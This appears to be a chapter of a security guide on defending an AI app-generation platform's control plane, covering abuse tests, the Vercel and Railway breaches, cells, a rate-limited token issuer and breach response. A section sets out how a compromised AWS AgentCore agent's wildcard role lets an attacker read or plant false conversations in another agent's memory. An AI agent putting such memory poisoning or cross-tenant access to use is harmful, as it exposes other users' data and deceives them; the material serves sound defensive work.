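1. The reviewer opens 20 accounts with disposable addresses, then 20 more with a single payment card. They record how many succeed, how long it takes and what it costs. The average cost is a.
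2. A free sandbox runs a harmless program that keeps the processor busy, first at full speed and then at half. The time until the platform slows or stops it is h for mining. A second sandbox resizes 5,000 photographs, and the platform shouldn't suspend it.
3. A script outside the browser reuses a test account's login to send the model questions that have nothing to do with the project. The platform refuses them or stops at the token limit.
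4. Code in a sandbox tries port 25, then opens connections to 1,000 addresses on a test network the reviewer controls. The network's log shows how many get out before the platform intervenes.
5. The reviewer publishes a copy of the invented company's login page that discards whatever a visitor types. They publish it once openly, once behind a CAPTCHA, and once by editing a harmless page that has already passed the check. They record how long each stays online.
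6. A colleague reports one of these pages through the public form on a Saturday night. Staff remove it along with two remixes that the reviewer placed in other accounts.
7. The page check runs on 300 ordinary apps, including shops with login and payment pages. If it wrongly blocks none of them, its false alarm rate is probably below 1%. On 50,000 apps even that could mean several hundred mistakes, so the platform should also track how many suspensions it reverses on appeal.

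## Protecting the control plane and its top-level credentials

An abusive account can misuse only what the platform offers to any customer, but the orchestrator can do far more because it has to create sandboxes, publish and delete apps, and fetch code and data for every tenant. On the example platform, it can use all four top-level credentials. Anyone who controls the orchestrator can open the florist's database the way the platform does, without escaping from a sandbox or stealing her login.

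### Seven ways into the orchestrator

| Way in | What happens on the example platform | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox escape | Code reaches the host and uses the credential that the host presents to the orchestrator | Host credentials that cover only that host's sandboxes |
| Sandbox output | A trusted service unpacks, displays or runs a file that generated code wrote | A separate sandbox for handling output |
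| Confused deputy | A tenant's request makes the orchestrator use its authority on someone else's project | The tenant's own token, attached to every internal request |
| Over-broad default role | A service with one job can reach everything in the cloud account | Permissions that name each resource |
| Staff account | A thief signs in as an engineer | Hardware-backed login and a second person for bulk reads |
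| Supplier | An attacker breaks into a company that has access to staff accounts or the cloud | Approval and narrow permissions for each outside service |
| Deployment pipeline | An attacker changes the platform's own code before release | Separate build machines and a second reviewer |

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks that authority. Suppose a tenant owns project 31,406 and asks the orchestrator to restore it from a snapshot that belongs to the florist. The API confirms that the tenant owns the project and passes the request on. The storage service receives the request from the orchestrator, which is allowed to open any snapshot, so it returns the florist's files. The tenant can then read them in their own project.

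An ownership check on the snapshot would stop this request. As a second safeguard, the orchestrator should attach a token that names the tenant. The storage service can then refuse access to any snapshot the token doesn't cover, even though the orchestrator could normally open it.

Cloud permissions can create the same problem. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* explains that all code in an AgentCore resource runs with the role attached at creation. An attacker who can create an interpreter and choose its role can therefore run code with more permissions than their own. The example platform's sandboxes need no role, so the orchestrator shouldn't have permission to attach one. AWS logs the creation of these resources by default, so staff can set an alert for any new one that has a role.

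### Vercel's April 2026 incident

The attack on Vercel began at Context.ai, a company that made an AI office suite that could use OAuth tokens to act in a user's other applications. OAuth lets a person give one service access to their account at another without sharing a password. The first service keeps a token, which can still work after the person changes the password.

According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), malware that steals saved logins infected a Context.ai employee's computer in about February 2026, reportedly after the employee downloaded Roblox game cheats. In March the attacker used the stolen logins to enter Context.ai's AWS environment. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the company detected and stopped that intrusion. The company learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

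Although Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, at least one of its employees had signed up for the office suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings apparently permitted.

According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into an internal environment. There the attacker listed customers' environment variables and decrypted those that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. Vercel hasn't explained exactly how the attacker got from the employee's Vercel account to the internal environment.

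Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypted all stored variables. But its systems could decrypt the "non-sensitive" ones so customers could view them in the dashboard. Customers couldn't view sensitive values after saving them, and the attacker doesn't appear to have read any. The sensitive setting was off by default, so a payment key or database password counted as non-sensitive unless someone had turned it on.

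The attack did not use any generated code. On the example platform, an attacker who got in this way could have read the florist's payment key even if her shop had clean packages, a sound microVM and strict egress rules. Spending the platform's whole security budget on sandboxes would leave this route open.

Vercel disclosed the incident on April 19 and first identified a limited group of affected customers. It then searched more of its network logs and its logs of variable reads, and found a few more compromised accounts. It also found a few accounts with signs of a separate compromise that didn't appear to have started at Vercel. It confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and Socket that the attacker hadn't altered its published packages. Vercel closed the incident on October 16.

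Customers may have been at risk before Vercel disclosed the breach. Trend Micro cites one customer who said that OpenAI had warned him on April 10 about a leaked key that he had stored only at Vercel. This is a single report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach then. A platform should treat a leak warning from a key's issuer as a possible sign of its own breach, and give customers an easy way to forward these warnings.

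Attackers had stolen customers' tokens from developer platforms before, at Heroku and Travis CI in 2022 and at CircleCI in 2023. GitHub confirmed that the GitHub tokens stolen in 2022 came from Heroku and Travis CI, not from GitHub itself, according to Patch Day Alert's *The Vercel breach is the Heroku/Travis CI playbook*.

### Vercel's new defaults

In April 2026 Vercel changed its command-line tool so that new production and preview variables were sensitive by default. In July it began removing sensitive values from build logs, but only those of 32 characters or more (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*). A 20-character database password could therefore still appear in a log.

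Vercel later replaced the sensitive setting with two types of variable. According to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, team members with access can read a saved Config value but can only replace a Secret. A team can also require each production secret to differ from the one used in previews, so that a leak from a preview doesn't expose the production secret.

The same update ended a policy that let a team force all its production and preview variables to be sensitive. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* says the policy ended because it also hid harmless settings. Developers can probably choose the right type for each value, but the florist may not know which of her values are dangerous to expose. An app generation platform should store every value as a secret unless it is on a short list of settings known to be public.

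### How one build credential opened Railway's other systems

*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker got from a customer build to the control plane of Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case. Railway ran several customers' builds on one virtual machine. At 07:28 UTC on October 20, 2026, the attacker used an unknown flaw to read some of that machine's files, including a credential that build servers used to upload finished apps.

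This was only a partial escape, and Railway had meant the credential only for build work. But Temporal, the software that scheduled Railway's builds, accepted it as proof of a trusted client. Through Temporal, the attacker read the records of other customers' builds, which included environment variables. *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы* (Antipov, 2026) gives the number of these records as 353.

The credential also gave access to saved copies of source code. Railway hosts some of its services on its own platform, and a recent build of its support site came from the repository that contains much of the company's internal code. The attacker copied that repository and used it to look for further weaknesses.

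An alert about unusual requests reached an engineer at 13:58, and Railway revoked the credential at 17:28, ten hours after the escape. It also limited which services the build servers could reach, then turned builds back on. But Railway didn't yet know about the stolen source code, and the attacker found another way in. Antipov explains that a cloud setting accepted identity tokens it should have rejected. The attacker used this to get temporary access to the infrastructure, then a login key, access to a management server and the means to decrypt customers' variables.

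For two and a half hours on October 21, the attacker sent requests to Railway's key management service, a system that decrypts data for approved programs. They looked mainly for keys to AI services. A key management service can keep its master key in hardware that never releases it, but this doesn't protect the data if an attacker can get the service to decrypt it.

Cooper and colleagues say the breach affected at most about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. Thieves ran up about $740,000 in unauthorised AI use with the stolen keys, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Antipov adds that the attacker also requested database and payment secrets, but Railway found no evidence of access to customers' databases.

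The example platform can avoid several of these weaknesses. Each internal service should accept only the credentials meant for it, and job records should contain a reference to a secret rather than its value. The platform should build its own code on machines that never run tenants' builds. Railway moved customers' builds to separate temporary virtual machines after the attack.

Railway was not an isolated case. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and later updates add three more. Nobody has shown that one group was responsible or that the platforms shared a flaw. Even so, the incidents are another reason to raise the likelihood of control-plane theft from 2 to 3 in the earlier threat ranking.

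### Default roles that reach every agent

Railway's scheduler accepted a credential meant for something else. A credential can also grant too much access from the start, as Unit 42 found in its second study of AgentCore. AWS's starter toolkit sets up an agent along with its memory, a store for its program and a role. The role's permissions used wildcards, which match every resource of a given type, so each agent could reach the other agents in the same AWS account.

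The researchers showed how an attacker who had compromised one agent could take over another's memory:

1. The attacker uses the first agent's role to download the second agent's container image, which holds its program and settings.
2. They find the identifier of the second agent's memory in a settings file inside the image.
3. They use the identifier to read the second agent's conversations or plant false ones.

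The role also allowed an agent to start any other agent and to run code in any interpreter in the account. Each interpreter has its own role, so an agent with few permissions could gain more by running code in an interpreter whose role had them. If the example platform ran every tenant's builder agent under such a role, one injected instruction in the florist's project could reach all 50,000 tenants.

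Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. AWS replied that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation that the roles were for development and testing. That is fair advice for engineers who read it, but a prototype built in a hurry can easily become the production system with its default role still attached. The build system should block any release in which a role has a wildcard, unless a named person has approved it.

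### Dividing the platform into cells

Wildcards in these roles match resources only within one cloud account, so splitting the platform across several accounts limits the damage. A cell is a complete copy of the services that handle tenants, with its own cloud account, orchestrator, databases and keys. Each cell serves a fixed group of tenants.

If the whole example platform shares one database administration key, anyone who steals it can reach all 50,000 tenants. Splitting the platform into 20 equal cells, each with its own key, reduces the exposure from one stolen key to 2,500 tenants. The keys must also be kept in different places. If one orchestrator can read all 20 from a single secret store, an attacker who compromises that orchestrator can still reach every tenant.

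Cells reduce the estimated number of tenants exposed each year from 12,500 to 625. If October's incidents mean that one theft a year is now more realistic than one every four years, the estimates rise to 50,000 without cells and 2,500 with them.

Cells can also keep free and paying tenants apart. With 100 running sandboxes in each cell, 16 cells can serve the 1,600 free sandboxes and four can serve the 400 paid ones, without any extra hosts.

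The other top-level credentials need narrower replacements too.

| Credential | Replacement | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account key | A role in each cell that can start and stop sandboxes but can't change permissions | Disrupt one cell |
| Code-hosting token | A short-lived token for one repository | Read or change one project until the token expires |
| Database administration key | A key in each cell, used only to create or change databases | Reach 2,500 tenants' data |
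| Model API key | A key in each cell with a daily spending limit | Spend that cell's allowance |

Some services have to stay shared, including the login page, the directory that records which cell each tenant uses, and the deployment pipeline. A hostile release sent through the pipeline could still reach every cell. The platform should send each release to one cell first and wait several hours before sending it to the rest. Emergency security fixes may have to move faster, with a second engineer's approval.

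Cells also cost money and take staff time. Staff have to patch and monitor 20 copies of everything, and one neglected cell can become the easiest way in for an attacker. A small team might begin with three or four cells and add more once it can create them automatically.

### An issuer with a speed limit

Within a cell, the orchestrator still needs access to any tenant who opens a project. It can get that access from a credential issuer, a small service that creates tokens, each limited to one tenant and a few actions. The issuer runs in its own cloud account and is the only service that can sign tokens. It checks with the login service that the tenant has an open session, because a compromised orchestrator could report a session that doesn't exist.

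If each token lasts 15 minutes, the 2,000 running sandboxes need about 133 new tokens a minute across all cells. If the platform caps the total at 200 a minute, an attacker who takes over the orchestrators and gets past the session check needs at least 250 minutes to obtain tokens for all 50,000 tenants. Without a cap, it might take less than a minute.

An attacker who used the full 200 would leave no tokens for honest tenants, whose sandboxes would start failing within 15 minutes. To stay unnoticed, the attacker could take only the 67 or so that honest tenants don't need, but getting all 50,000 would then take about 12 and a half hours.

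The delay helps only if someone reacts in time. Railway took three and a half hours from the first alert to revoke its stolen credential. At 200 a minute, an attacker could collect tokens for 42,000 tenants in that time, so the issuer also needs an automatic stop.

The stop should count different tenants, not tokens. If sessions last an hour, about 4,000 tenants use the example platform in any hour. An issuer that pauses at 5,000 tenants would stop the attacker after about 1,000 extra tenants. A holiday rush could also trigger the pause, so staff need a quick way to check the cause and raise the limit. Two people should have to approve a higher limit, so that an attacker with one engineer's login can't raise it.

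The cap also has to leave room for the harness to renew tokens early, which avoids gaps. If it renews each token after 12 minutes, normal demand rises to about 167 tokens a minute. Renewing after ten minutes would reach the cap. Each cell should have its own share of the cap, about ten tokens a minute, with a short queue for brief peaks. These figures cover only sandboxes where tenants are building. Published apps need a separate limit because they run all day.

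### Staff accounts and suppliers

Engineers sometimes need to bypass these limits to repair the platform, so their accounts are nearly as useful to an attacker as the orchestrator. A hardware security key protects their logins by signing a request that includes the address of the site they are visiting. A fake login page can relay passwords and one-time codes, as pages that attackers hosted on Lovable did, but it can't use that signature to log in to the real site.

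A hardware key on the Google login might not have stopped the Vercel attacker, because a stolen OAuth token works without a password or second factor. The platform should therefore block outside applications from accessing staff accounts until its security team has approved them. It should also ask for the hardware key again whenever an engineer enters a production system, because a thief who controls the engineer's email would still lack the key. That access should end after an hour or so.

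Reading many tenants' secrets should take two people. A support engineer might open one tenant's settings alone after that tenant asks for help, but a request covering more than 20 tenants would wait until a second engineer approved it with their own hardware key. The issuer has to enforce this rule, because an attacker who controls the dashboard can skip the dashboard's checks. Two people should always be on call so that approval doesn't delay an urgent repair.

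Suppliers can also have direct access to the cloud account. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how, between October 14 and 26, 2026, an attacker used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, a data-processing service. Qubole's customers had created roles in their own accounts that Qubole's account could assume. The attacker used those roles to enter several customers' environments, collect secrets and read stored files.

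The platform should list every role that trusts an outside account, delete the ones it no longer uses, and limit the rest to the data each supplier needs. The list should include services that employees adopted without a contract, since Context.ai would have been missing from any list of Vercel's paid suppliers.

### Handling output from a sandbox

Generated code can attack the control plane without escaping its sandbox if a trusted service mishandles the code's output. The florist's finished app arrives as an archive, and its build produces logs, error messages and perhaps a picture for the dashboard. Hostile code can control the contents of all of these.

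The platform should unpack each project archive in a fresh sandbox that has no credentials. The unpacking program should reject links and file paths that lead outside the project, and stop if the contents exceed a set size. Staff tools should show logs as plain text, because a log that the browser treats as a web page could run a script with an engineer's login. The platform should build the deploy command from its own records. If the command reads its destination from a settings file in the archive, a tenant could enter another tenant's app as the destination and overwrite it.

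### Tests with a borrowed credential

A reviewer can copy a working credential from a test host and check what it gives access to. This check would probably have revealed the fault in Railway's scheduler before an attacker found it. The tests use two test tenants, A and B, in different cells.

1. The reviewer presents the host's credential to every internal service. Only the services on a written list accept it.
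2. A asks the orchestrator to restore, copy, export and publish A's project, using the identifiers of B's snapshots and archives. Every request fails.
3. The reviewer takes control of the orchestrator in A's cell and tries to read B's project, database and secrets. They get nothing.
4. A script requests tokens for 1,500 test tenants with simulated sessions as fast as it can. The issuer pauses before it has served them all, and an engineer gets an alert.
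5. A staff test account tries to authorise an unknown outside application, then to read 21 test tenants' secrets without a second approval. Both attempts fail.
6. A publishes an archive with a link to a marker file outside the project and a settings file that names B's app. The marker doesn't appear in A's app, and B's app doesn't change.

### Responding to a breach

Platform operators should decide the order of their response in advance, because staff will be working under pressure and the attacker may still be active. The steps are to contain the attack, revoke any credentials the attacker may hold, rotate the keys that tenants still need, find out which secrets the attacker read, and notify the people affected. Some steps will overlap.

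To contain the attack, staff cut off the affected cell, stop its builds and deployments, and save its logs and disks where the attacker can't change them. They should assume the attacker has copied everything the stolen credential could read. Railway resumed builds without knowing that its source code had gone, and had to stop them again the next morning.

The platform can revoke its own tokens and login sessions immediately. Railway expelled the attacker at 09:24 UTC on October 21 but did not end all user sessions and tokens until 20:19, almost 11 hours later. The platform should revoke them sooner, because an attacker with a stolen session that is still valid can return as an ordinary customer.

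Other companies issue many of the keys that tenants store. Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, reports that Railway asked AI providers to revoke its customers' keys without waiting for the customers to act. A platform should have emergency contacts at the most common AI, payment and email companies before an incident.

A worried tenant may delete their project instead, but this doesn't revoke its keys. When the florist creates a payment key, the payment company records it as valid, and the platform stores only a copy. Deleting her project removes that copy but doesn't change the payment company's record, so a thief's copy still works. Vercel warned customers to replace their secrets before deleting projects or accounts. Deletion can also destroy her list of keys to replace. The platform should show that list before it deletes a project, with a link to the page where she can cancel each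 key.

Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and getting the app to use it. Ideally, staff install the new key before they revoke the old one, so that the app keeps running. But if a thief is already using the old key, staff should revoke it first and accept the interruption. Railway had paused all deployments when it told customers to replace every secret, so any customer whose app needed a new deployment to pick up a key had to wait. Builds for all plans were back by 22:49 UTC the next day, about 26 hours after the notice. A credential broker lets the platform change the key outside the app, without a build.

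To work out what the attacker read, staff need a record of each secret the platform decrypted, when, and for which service. Railway's logs showed which environments the attacker might have decrypted but not which values they obtained. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) says the figure of 100,000 workspaces is therefore an upper limit, not a confirmed count. The issuer and the secret store should send their records to a separate account where the orchestrator can add but not delete entries. If the logs can't rule out that the attacker read a secret, staff should treat it as stolen.

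A platform shouldn't wait for a complete count before notifying its customers. Railway published its first notice on October 21, while it was still investigating. When a breach involves personal data, European law gives the company responsible for the data 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator. The florist may have that duty for her customers' records, so she needs to hear early enough to meet it.

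The notice should tell her what to do in terms she can follow: "Someone may have copied the key your shop uses to take payments. Cancel it on your payment company's site, create a new one and enter it here." It should also give the earliest date the attacker may have had the key, so she can check for refunds or charges she didn't make. If staff later find more affected tenants, as Vercel did, they should write to those tenants directly and not rely on an updated web page.
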